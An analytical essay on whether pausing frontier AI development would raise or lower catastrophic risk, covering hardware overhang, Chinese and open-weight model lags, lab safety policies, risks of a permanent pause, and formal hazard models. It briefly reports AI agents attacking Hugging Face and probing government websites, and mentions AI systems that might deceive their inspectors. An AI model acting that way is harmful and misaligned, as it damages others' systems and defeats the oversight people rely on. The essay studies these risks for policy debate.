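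Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to pause data center construction. It would leave less hardware overhang than a ban on large training runs because it would restrict the stock of chips and let developers keep training on those they have. Commenters on the 2023 post similarly suggested that governments delay chip factories, because a five-year delay to a factory is harder to make up than a delay to software. Leicht opposes the bill and argues that computing power would move abroad if only the United States acted. In that case, the overhang would shrink in the United States while development continued elsewhere.

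### Lifting a pause gradually

Stein-Perlman argues that slowing AI leads to rapid progress later only if developers can catch up and either the restriction ends suddenly or they evade it. Governments could prevent a sudden end by raising the limit a little at a time.

In the example with 6.25 times as many chips available as the last run used, suppose regulators let the limit rise fivefold a year, the old pace of growth, while the stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold. The gap then halves every year and closes after about two years and eight months, and training runs never grow faster than they did before the pause. After a complete halt, regulators would also have to allow for better methods. With 100-fold gains, a run at the old limit would be equivalent to one 100 times as large using the old methods, so the first limit would have to be far below the old one. Plan A avoids the problem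 by limiting capability directly, but inspectors would then have to measure capability accurately. The MIRI researchers' agreement would limit the gains by banning much of the research that produces them.

Belrose expected governments to end a pause in a rushed or haphazard way. Stein-Perlman lists several ways a limit might end suddenly. It might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a rival's breakthrough. Heninger expects the opposite, because the people who won a ban would still be there to defend it and restrictions are easier to pass than to repeal. When biologists lifted their 1974 moratorium on experiments with recombinant DNA, they replaced it with strict guidelines and later relaxed some of them.

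Biologists could take their time because no rival was about to overtake them. If an AI pause ended because another country was catching up, there would be no time for a gradual exit, and chips and methods would already have accumulated. Plan A's rule is that both sides then destroy their added computing power, but this would require two governments that no longer trust each other to carry out an agreement.

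## Would a pause pass the lead to less careful companies and countries?

Displacement starts on the first day of a pause, whereas overhang matters when the pause ends. Companies and countries that keep going begin to gain on those that have stopped. If they take fewer precautions, a pause could delay dangerous AI slightly but also make it more dangerous.

Suppose a careful company has an 80% chance of being the first to build AI that could escape human control. The risk of extinction is 20% if the company gets there first and 30% if a careless rival does, so the total risk is (0.8 × 20%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 22%. If the company pauses alone, the extra safety work cuts the risk from its own AI to 15%, but its chance of being first falls to 50%, and the total rises to 22.5%. If the rival's AI carried a risk of only 25%, the same pause would lower the total from 21% to 20%. With these invented numbers,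 the pause raises the total risk only if the rival's risk is above about 28%.

Shifting the lead toward rivals therefore makes a pause harmful only if they gain a lot of ground and are also much more dangerous than the developers that pause. There is good evidence about how much ground they could gain, but much less about how dangerous they would be.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of AI development, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead on AI, he said, "nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Days later, Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

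Bessent is worried about national power, and he can hold that worry without believing that Chinese AI is more likely to kill 10% of humanity. For his worry to imply that a pause would raise the risk of catastrophe, Chinese developers would have to be more likely than American ones to lose control of their systems or use them to kill, or "catastrophe" would have to include lasting domination by an authoritarian state. Amodei wants to slow down, but he also wrote in September that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" to the world.

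Beijing didn't welcome Amodei's essay. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun blamed "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" for disrupting global AI governance. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he also called on all parties to promote "open and inclusive development". The essay had given China a reason to be suspicious. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) notes that Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad.

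Bessent is probably right that China would not follow if the United States paused alone, since nothing in these replies suggests that it would. But the replies are weak evidence about whether China would agree to a joint pause, because the ministry was answering an American executive who wanted China's cooperation but also wanted to keep it behind in AI.

### How far behind are the followers?

Researchers usually measure a lead by how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best one today. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months in data that run to the end of 2025, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months.

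More recent estimates disagree. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had examined. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier, although the tests DeepSeek itself chose suggested about two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and some were private, so developers could not have trained on those answers. It estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, which makes it possible to compare models tested on different tasks. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had roughly 12 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

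In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models at hacking. On average, it got to step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models got to step 28.5. It also failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 software-exploit tasks, while the leading models succeeded in about 20.

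Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, seem to lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds a wider gap for hacking alone. The hacking gap should matter more to somebody worried about AI that attacks computer networks.

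Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the newest figures. On December 3 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

These lags change with the timing of releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the gap then grew by a day each day because Moonshot had released nothing better. A pause that began on December 3 would have started with a measured gap of 93 days, but Moonshot would have been a month further into its work on the next model. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. OpenAI, for example, revealed in September that it had an unreleased model more powerful than the one it had just put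 on sale. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, so it's unclear whether the true lead is longer or shorter than the public one.

A lead measured in test scores is harder to use, because it doesn't show how long catching up would take and it depends heavily on the test. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3%, the smallest on record. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% on a set of hard science questions, but on a private test of software engineering DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

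### How long a pause would use up the lead?

If a leader stops completely and its rival keeps improving as fast as the frontier used to, the rival draws level in exactly the time it was behind. More generally,

time until the rival draws level = L / (s − r)

where L is the lead in months, s is the rival's speed and r is the leader's speed during the pause, both as fractions of the old pace of the frontier. A complete stop means that r is zero. The formula also covers a slowdown. If the leader drops to half speed and the rival keeps up the full pace, a three-month lead lasts six months. If the rival drops to half speed too, it never draws level.

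The table applies this to the estimates above and two others. Bessent has put the American lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects a gap of up to nine months as chip controls and a crackdown on copying American models start to hurt Chinese labs.

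| Source of the estimate | Who is behind | Lag, and the full stop that would use it up if the rival keeps the old pace | Full stop that would use it up if the rival moves at half that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model | 3 months | 6 months |
| Bessent | China | 3 to 6 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 months | 8 months |
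| Barry | Open-weight models, in hacking | 6 to 7 months | 12 to 14 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models | 7 months | 14 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 16 months |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models, a forecast | Up to 9 months | Up to 18 months |

By all of these estimates, the United States would lose the lead if it paused alone for two years, even if its rivals moved at half speed. It could pause for two or three months and keep the lead under almost all of them.

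A pause can do harm even if it uses up only part of a lead. A company that returns from a pause with a one-month lead has less time for safety work before its next release than a company with a six-month lead. A country may also value its lead as leverage in negotiations. In May, Bessent said that Beijing was interested in discussing AI guardrails because of the American lead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If he is right, a long unilateral pause would weaken China's incentive to join a mutual one.

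Development could also move to countries other than China. Belrose expected governments outside a pause to use it to attract AI companies, and the least cautious researchers to take jobs with labs in those countries, perhaps remotely. Open-weight models make such a move easier, since a company anywhere with enough chips can now start from a model that is three months old. The prediction is plausible but still conjecture, because no country has imposed a pause that would test it.

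### What followers borrow from the leaders

Whether a rival would keep its pace during a pause depends partly on how it has been making progress. One shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse at hacking than at other tasks. Quartz (2026) reported that Bessent threatened in July to sanction Chinese models built by stealing from American ones. Followers also use American chips and learn from the methods that leading labs publish.

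A common reply to the displacement argument is that if Chinese labs have been moving quickly because American labs go first, an American pause should slow them down too.

The reply is more convincing about whether rivals would overtake the leading companies than about whether they would catch up. Companies that pause training usually keep selling their existing models, so a rival could keep learning from those models until it matched them. After that, it would have no better model to learn from. If a rival closed the last three months of the gap at full speed and then advanced at half speed, it would end a one-year American pause four and a half months ahead, compared with nine months if it never slowed down.

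A rival without enough chips is slow at both copying and exploring, so the American government could lengthen a safe pause by withholding chips from rivals while its own companies stop.

It is uncertain how much the followers depend on the leaders. Chinese labs have never drawn level on Epoch AI's measure in the last three years, which could be because they mostly follow the leaders' work or because they have equally good ideas but fewer chips. How fast they would progress if the leader stopped depends on which explanation is right, and only a pause would show that clearly.

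### Would they be less careful?

Displacement is harmful only if the developers who gain ground are more dangerous than those who lose it. There is some evidence that they are when it comes to misuse. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits or carry out attacks. American companies run safeguards on the public versions of their strongest models, but the institutes switched these off for testing, so they didn't measure how well the safeguards work. Moonshot, the Chinese company that developed Kimi K3, also planned to publish the model's weights, and people who download a model can remove its safeguards. Kimi K3 is well behind the frontier, but it completed an entire simulated attack by itself in one of ten attempts, so a model at that level can already do damage.

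The evidence on loss of control is weaker and implicates China less clearly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and probed US government websites belonged to OpenAI. That may be because OpenAI had the most capable agents, or because it was more open about what they did, but it is hard to argue from these events that an American lead keeps AI under control. Chinese officials have also expressed concern. Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

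In the example at the start of this section, the careful company's AI carried a 20% risk and the rival's carried 30%. If the rival's risk is also 20%, the pause lowers the total risk from 20% to 17.5%, even though the company loses much of its lead. People who agree about the length of the lead can therefore disagree about whether a pause raises or lowers the risk, because one thinks Chinese developers are reckless and the other thinks they are about as careful as American ones.

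### A pause that China joins

A pause would not pass the lead to less careful developers if every leading developer stopped at once and each could check on the others. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar in September that limits adopted by single companies or countries would be hard to maintain until the United States, China and the major labs negotiated together. He compared the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which the danger eventually became serious enough that rivals had to start discussing limits.

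A mutual pause would have to include more than the leaders. An outsider that is L months behind and moves at speed s reaches the frozen frontier after L/s months, so a two-year pause must cover everyone who could get there in two years. On the figures above, that includes Amazon and all the leading Chinese labs. Since anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which outsiders could catch up depends mainly on who has enough chips, and that is why both Plan A and the MIRI researchers' agreement rely on tracking chips.

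The United States and China have talked about AI, but not publicly about a pause. Lawder reported in May that their delegations were discussing guardrails in Beijing and would draw up best practices to keep the most powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. An agreement on such practices wouldn't require either country to slow down. It would be easier to reach than a pause and would give officials experience in dealing with each other on AI.

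Denying China chips, as Amodei proposes, protects the American lead and so makes a short unilateral pause safer. It also makes a mutual pause harder to negotiate, because China would be agreeing to stop while behind, at the request of a country trying to keep it there. Amodei accepts that pacing AI worldwide will need China's cooperation. A government that expects to get that cooperation has reason to offer chips in return, as participants in the 2023 Metaculus workshop imagined, while one that doesn't has reason to withhold them.

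### Why the careful would stop first

The lead can also pass between companies in one country, and probably faster, since the leading American labs are closer to one another in capability than to Chinese labs. A voluntary pause makes this especially likely because the companies most worried about the danger are the most likely to stop.

Suppose five companies estimate the risk that their next model causes a catastrophe at 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and each will pause if its estimate is above 4%. Three pause, and the two with the lowest estimates continue developing more advanced models. Those two may be right about their own models. But if all five models are equally dangerous and the companies differ only in judgment, the pause leaves frontier development to the companies that underestimate the risk most.

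A company that paused would expect to lose revenue, among other things. Axios reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a general test of text while costing 40% less. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June, so a company that paused for even a few months could lose customers to a cheaper model that is just as good.

A company that pauses might also lose staff, as researchers who want to work on the strongest systems leave for labs still building them. But a company that carries on can lose staff too, as Anthropic did in September.

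A leading company may also influence its rivals' safety practices. Amodei's September plan asked frontier companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). A company whose models had fallen a year behind would probably find it harder to set an example that rivals felt they had to match.

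Finally, safety researchers at a paused company would be studying weaker models than those its rivals were selling. This would matter little at first, but after a year the most important failures might appear only at other companies. Evaluators with access to several labs could partly make up for this if they were free to share what they learned.

All four losses are predictions, because no leading company has stopped for long enough while its rivals carried on for anyone to measure them. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, a little under half of Raschka's 93-day gap, is a possible test. But Anthropic delayed only pretraining, whose results reach customers months later, so any loss would not show up yet.

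### What companies promise

Some companies have written the concern that a pause would favor less careful developers into their safety policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped the unilateral commitment. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said it would still delay development if it was leading the field and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

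That condition amounts to a promise of a surgical pause, and it depends on a company knowing that it is ahead. If two labs were a few weeks apart and couldn't see each other's private models, both could believe they were second, and neither would have to stop.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, say publicly that it is making the adjustment, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause is about safeguards rather than pauses, but the logic is similar, in that a company expects its own caution to achieve less when a rival is careless.

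OpenAI's leaders have since talked more about restraint. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Altman says that pacing doesn't mean stopping, but that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wrote that the company would push for international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". None of these statements commits OpenAI to stop while others continue.

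OpenAI's unilateral actions have gone further than its promises. Besides its two halts, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due out in October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on September 28. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

This is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes hold back a product for safety, but weak evidence about whether a pause would pass the lead to rivals. A company that withholds a release loses sales, but it still has the model and can study it or use it in research. Its rivals gain customers but don't necessarily catch up in capability. A company that paused training would give up more, because it would have no new model to study or use.

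In November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits would apply to every lab, which answers the argument that a pause would pass the lead to less careful developers, provided that each company can see the others complying. But the proposal doesn't name anyone to check compliance, so a lab that honored the limits would be in much the same position as one that paused alone. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could do some of the checking, but only at companies that let them in.

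Laws that bind every American company would be a surer solution, and a company that fears being displaced by less careful competitors should want them. OpenAI says it supports mandatory national safety requirements. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses it of working to weaken or defeat proposals in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits. A company could consistently want one federal rule rather than many state ones. Still, a company's lobbying on rules that would also bind its competitors is better evidence of its concern about displacement than its public statements.

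### Are the careful labs driving the race?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on the day of Bessent's remarks that he was leaving. He said he would not contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI to build systems that would be hard or impossible to control. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," he wrote, adding that neither company was acting responsibly.

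Coxon's criticism challenges the displacement argument in two ways. First, the supposedly careful companies may not be careful enough for it to matter who leads. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, partly agreed. He publicly supported Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he also thinks the company is trying its best. If Anthropic's best efforts and a rival's weaker ones would both probably fail, a pause that passed the lead to the rival would add little risk.

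Careful companies may be making their rivals go faster, but the argument that a pause would pass the lead to less careful developers treats the rivals' speed as fixed. When one lab releases a strong new model, its rivals learn what is possible, can more easily raise money for the next attempt, and have a reason to hurry. If that pressure matters, a pause by one company would also slow the others somewhat.

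In the opening example, the company's chance of being first fell from 80% to 50% when it paused. If its rivals also eased off and the chance fell only to 65%, the total risk would be (0.65 × 15%) + (0.35 × 30%) = 20.25%, which is 1.75 points lower than without a pause. The pause would then lower the risk instead of raising it because the rivals slowed down too, even though they are just as careless as before.

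Coxon saw one company from the inside, so his opinion that it is racing deserves weight. But it is one person's judgment, and it can't show how OpenAI would have behaved if Anthropic had held back. There is little evidence on how rivals respond. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, which suggests that one lab can lead another toward caution when the precaution requires little sacrifice. Anthropic's pretraining delay came about two months after OpenAI's second halt, but Amodei had been calling for slower progress before that halt, so it is hard to say whether the halt influenced the delay. The competitive pressure that makes labs afraid to pause alone also gives some reason to think that a pause by a leading lab would slow the others.

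## Could a temporary pause become permanent, and would that count as a catastrophe?

If every country joins a pause, no outside rival can take the lead, but no rival's progress will force the pause to end either. Some opponents fear that such a pause would become permanent. They argue that people might never agree to lift it, and that the powers governments would need to enforce it could become a lasting tyranny. Either outcome could happen without killing anyone, so whether a pause seems to raise or lower the risk can depend on how a forecaster defines catastrophe.

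### What enforcement would take

Nora Belrose warned in 2023 that a global pause could lead to lasting tyranny, and Matthew Barnett set out the reasoning in the same debate. Governments have repeatedly failed to get rid of tax havens, he argued, because a country that undercuts the others attracts their capital. Barnett thinks a country that broke a ban on advanced AI could gain far more than any tax haven does, perhaps becoming richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He concludes that only something close to a world government could hold every country to a ban for several decades, and that building one might mean war with countries that refused to join.

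Enforcement would also get harder as AI gets cheaper to train. Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train today, better methods cut the computing power it needs threefold each year (the MIRI researchers' estimate), and chips become 30% more cost-effective each year. The cost would then fall almost fourfold a year and reach $1 million after about five years. Inspectors might start by watching a few dozen companies and governments and end up watching thousands of universities and small firms. Governments could slow the fall in cost by banning research on better methods, as the MIRI researchers propose. But Barnett points out that much of this research consists of small experiments and published papers, so a ban would restrict what people regard as free speech.

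Max Hodak, co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, made a similar objection in November at the DealBook Summit in New York. On the same panel, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Hodak said that enforcing one would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). Hendrycks's proposal would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and let labs keep selling access to their existing models. Enforcement would at first mean watching large data centers, which are hard to hide. Hodak's description fits the later years better, when much smaller machines might be enough to train a dangerous model.

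Supporters of a pause reply that governments already control nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons without the world having become totalitarian, and that large data centers are currently no harder to control. This is a good answer for the first few years of a pause, but it weakens with time because making a nuclear bomb still takes a large industrial effort, while training a given model gets cheaper every year. Nuclear controls also failed to stop Pakistan and North Korea from building bombs. The world has survived that, but if a single superintelligence could be fatal, governments would need much stricter controls on AI than they have on these weapons.

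Barnett fears that the damage would outlast the pause. He cites East Germany, where people still vote for socialist politicians more often than western Germans do, decades after communist rule ended. This shows that a police state can change a society's politics for a long time. But the East German state collapsed after about 40 years, which is weak evidence against the idea that such a regime would last forever.

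Tyranny is also possible without a pause. The forecasting panel described earlier expected rapid AI progress to make large democracies more likely to turn authoritarian. The tyranny argument therefore holds only if enforcing a pause is more likely to produce a lasting dictatorship than the AI that the pause prevents. Barnett accepted that a global police state would be better than a global AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of showing that it was, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult and to act on it. The attack on Hugging Face weakens this argument and Belrose's.

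### Why people might never lift it

Barnett divided past moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans. The biologists' 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments soon ended, but governments turned the 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests into a treaty in 1963, and many countries still ban human cloning. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down some nuclear plants for three months, then decided to give up nuclear power altogether. Regulation can also have an effect similar to a ban. Building a nuclear plant is legal in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely changed since 1990, partly because regulators kept adding requirements.

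From cases like these, Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. The historical cases do little to narrow this wide range. Few people stood to make a fortune from cloning humans, whereas companies and governments would press hard to resume AI development.

He thought a temporary pause would probably be extended by default because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. If people who fear that an AI could deceive its inspectors also refuse to resume without proof, the pause could last for decades or even centuries. A regulator who only had to find the risk acceptably low could lift it much sooner. Fear of a sudden jump in capability could also make governments reluctant to lift a pause.

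In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) suggests another route to a permanent pause. He compares a society deciding when to launch superintelligence to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. When the agreed date arrives, people may think "not today", and think the same on the next date. This could happen even if everyone is consistent. Healthy middle-aged people might sensibly prefer to wait a few decades, and by then a new generation of healthy middle-aged people would be in charge. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about it in a world with a single dominant power or an international body free to choose the date.

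How likely a pause is to become permanent therefore depends on its form. A surgical pause by one company ends as soon as a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer than it should, and Bostrom thinks this is more likely if it results from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. He thinks a tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. Such a ban is also the best protection against passing the lead to careless developers, so governments that design a pause to prevent this make it more likely to last too long.

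*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which a leading lab would stop its work on capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its example didn't persuade others to stop. A pause that fails this way can't become permanent. If the others do stop, somebody still has to decide when all the companies may resume.

### If the money disappears

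A pause might also last because investors lose interest. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that AI progress depends on Moore's law (the long-run improvement in chips) and growing investment, which in turn depends on momentum, debt prices and market mood. Once a pause broke that momentum, restarting would be hard, and only Moore's law would be left to push AI forward. On this view, a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long period with little money or progress.

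But an AI winter need not be permanent. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, and recovered both times. Suppose a pause cut spending on AI chips to a tenth of its present level and spending never recovered. If chips kept becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, the smaller budget would buy as much computing power as today's after about nine years. That would be a serious delay, but far short of never building superintelligence. A collapse in spending would also limit the hardware overhang, so nobody can consistently give full weight to both the fear of a permanent winter and the fear of an overhang.

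### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2026), who led AI Impacts' 2023 survey, thinks a pause is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, she compares people who worry about this to somebody on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, future generations are unlikely to forget about it. She also sees no good reason for people today to run huge risks just to keep their successors from making the decision. However, she finds the opposite view so strange that she says she may be missing something.

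Grace and Barnett may disagree less than they seem to. Barnett's 10% to 50% estimate is for a delay of more than ten years, which he says need not be permanent. A 25-year pause would fit his description without contradicting Grace. It would be a grave loss to people who died waiting for better medicine, but humanity could still build everything it would otherwise have built.

Her reply works best against the fears about investment and proof, because future investors can change their minds and future regulators can accept a lower standard. It is less convincing against tyranny, since people living under a lasting dictatorship couldn't choose to restart AI development. Their rulers might want to, though, because a regime powerful enough to stop everyone else from building AI would have strong reasons to build it for itself. That would end the pause and leave the regime in sole control.

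### When the definition decides the sign

Suppose a pause would cut the risk of extinction from AI from 10% to 5%, but would also create a 7% chance that humanity stagnates permanently. Extinction and permanent stagnation can't both happen, so the chance of one or the other with a pause would be 12%.

| What counts as a catastrophe | Risk without the pause | Risk with the pause | Risk effect |
|---|---|---|---|
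| Extinction only | 10% | 5% | −5 points |
| Extinction or permanent stagnation | 10% | 12% | +2 points |

If two forecasters define catastrophe differently, they could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a pause raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. Many people who write about existential risk use a broad definition that includes anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential, even if everybody survives.

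The narrow definition can make a permanent ban look like a complete success. A ban that does nothing for safety research but has a 50% chance of lasting forever would halve the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, because in half of all futures nobody would build the dangerous AI. That is exactly as good as the pause in the table on the narrow definition, but on the wider one the ban would raise the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 55%.

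The definition of catastrophe matters less to people who share Grace's view. If the chance of permanent stagnation is 1% instead of 7%, a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 points on the narrow definition and 4 points on the wider one. On the wider definition, a pause raises the risk only if it adds more than 5 points of stagnation risk, because it removes 5 points of extinction risk.

Forecasters who adopt the wider definition also have to apply it to the world without a pause. Suppose there is a 3% chance that unrestrained AI lets a dictator rule forever, and the pause would remove that danger. The risk of catastrophe is then 13% without the pause and 12% with it, so the pause lowers the risk after all.

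A lasting ban on frontier AI might not cause stagnation. Under Hendrycks's proposal, scientists could still use narrow models and today's general ones, so medicine and other technology could keep advancing for a long time. Someone who thinks humanity can reach most of its potential without superintelligence should consider stagnation much less likely than a lasting ban.

### How bad would a permanent pause be?

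Both definitions are crude, because one ignores stagnation and the other treats it as equal to extinction. A person who thinks stagnation is w times as bad as extinction can instead weigh the two changes in the example:

−5 + 7w

The total is zero when w is 5/7, or about 71%. Someone who cares about nothing else should favor the pause if they think stagnation is less than about 71% as bad as extinction, and oppose it if they think stagnation is worse than that.

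Bostrom's paper gives one way to choose w, based on the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence could cure aging and give them about 1,400. Launching it now would then give them a longer average life than never launching it, as long as the risk of extinction was below 97%. Permanent stagnation would deprive them of 1,360 of those 1,400 years, so on this measure it is about 97% as bad as extinction.

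The pause in the example then looks harmful. Without it, people have a 90% chance of living 1,400 years, an average of 1,260. With it, they have an 88% chance of 1,400 years and a 7% chance of 40, an average of about 1,235 before accounting for people who die during the pause. But Bostrom also considers a world in which superintelligence extends life to only 60 years. Stagnation is then just a third as bad as extinction, and the average is higher with the pause, at 55.6 years compared with 54. Whether people alive today should want this pause therefore depends on how much they expect superintelligence to extend their lives.

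Bostrom does favor some delay. His basic model weighs it much as Carlsmith does, by comparing the risk that research removes each year with that year's deaths from other causes. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, waiting a year cuts the risk by about 2 percentage points. That is barely more than the loss from people dying in the meantime, so the best delay is only eight months. The table shows some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

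| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that researchers learn fastest just after they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then study the system itself. The best plan is then often to build such a system quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

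These calculations assume that somebody can end the delay at the best moment, but Bostrom says nobody has that much control over the date. He lists 14 ways in which a pause or the campaign for one could go wrong, including a control apparatus that pushes the world toward totalitarianism and a short moratorium that becomes a "de facto permaban". He left out the chance that a pause never ends when calculating the best delays in the table, so that risk is additional.

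Bostrom planned a second analysis that would include future generations and look for the timing that minimizes existential risk, but he set it aside. People who care about those generations would accept much longer delays to reduce the risk of extinction, but they would also lose more if a delay became permanent. Their choice of w depends on what they think a stagnant world would be like. If they think it could support thousands of generations of decent lives, they might consider stagnation half as bad as extinction, and the pause in the example would be worth 1.5 points of extinction risk. If they think most of the future's value depends on technology that a stagnant world would never develop, w is close to 1 and the same pause does more harm than good.

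## Under what conditions do formal models find that a pause helps or harms?

Bostrom's calculations treat humanity as a single decision-maker choosing when to launch superintelligence. The choice is more complicated when there are rivals, because the danger each one faces depends on what the others do. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that are racing to build advanced AI and could agree to stop in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Gan applies the same equations to one lab in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and to several competing labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

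### The parts of the model

The model covers progress from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this takes the leading country 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months, and better AI speeds up the research that produces its successors, so the second half of this progress takes only about three months. Three quarters of the danger comes in that half.

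The danger at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

- λ (the hazard) is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Catastrophe here means a catastrophic failure or a loss of human control over AI.
- F is the capability of the best model, from 0 at the start of the climb to 1 at the end, and Ḟ is the speed at which it is rising.
- h(F) is the monthly danger of having a model of that capability in use.
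- k(F) is the danger of each further step in capability.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole rise in F. A pause sets Ḟ to zero, so only the h(F) term remains, while S and the stock of chips keep growing.

Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. The group judged that advancing AI capabilities at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that a year's delay under strict safety rules would cut this to about 40%. Gan sets the speed of safety learning so that a 12-month pause lowers the risk by the same amount. Each month of ordinary safety research then removes 8.3% of all later hazard. A lab that moves its capability researchers' chips to safety work during a pause learns about 2.2 times as fast.

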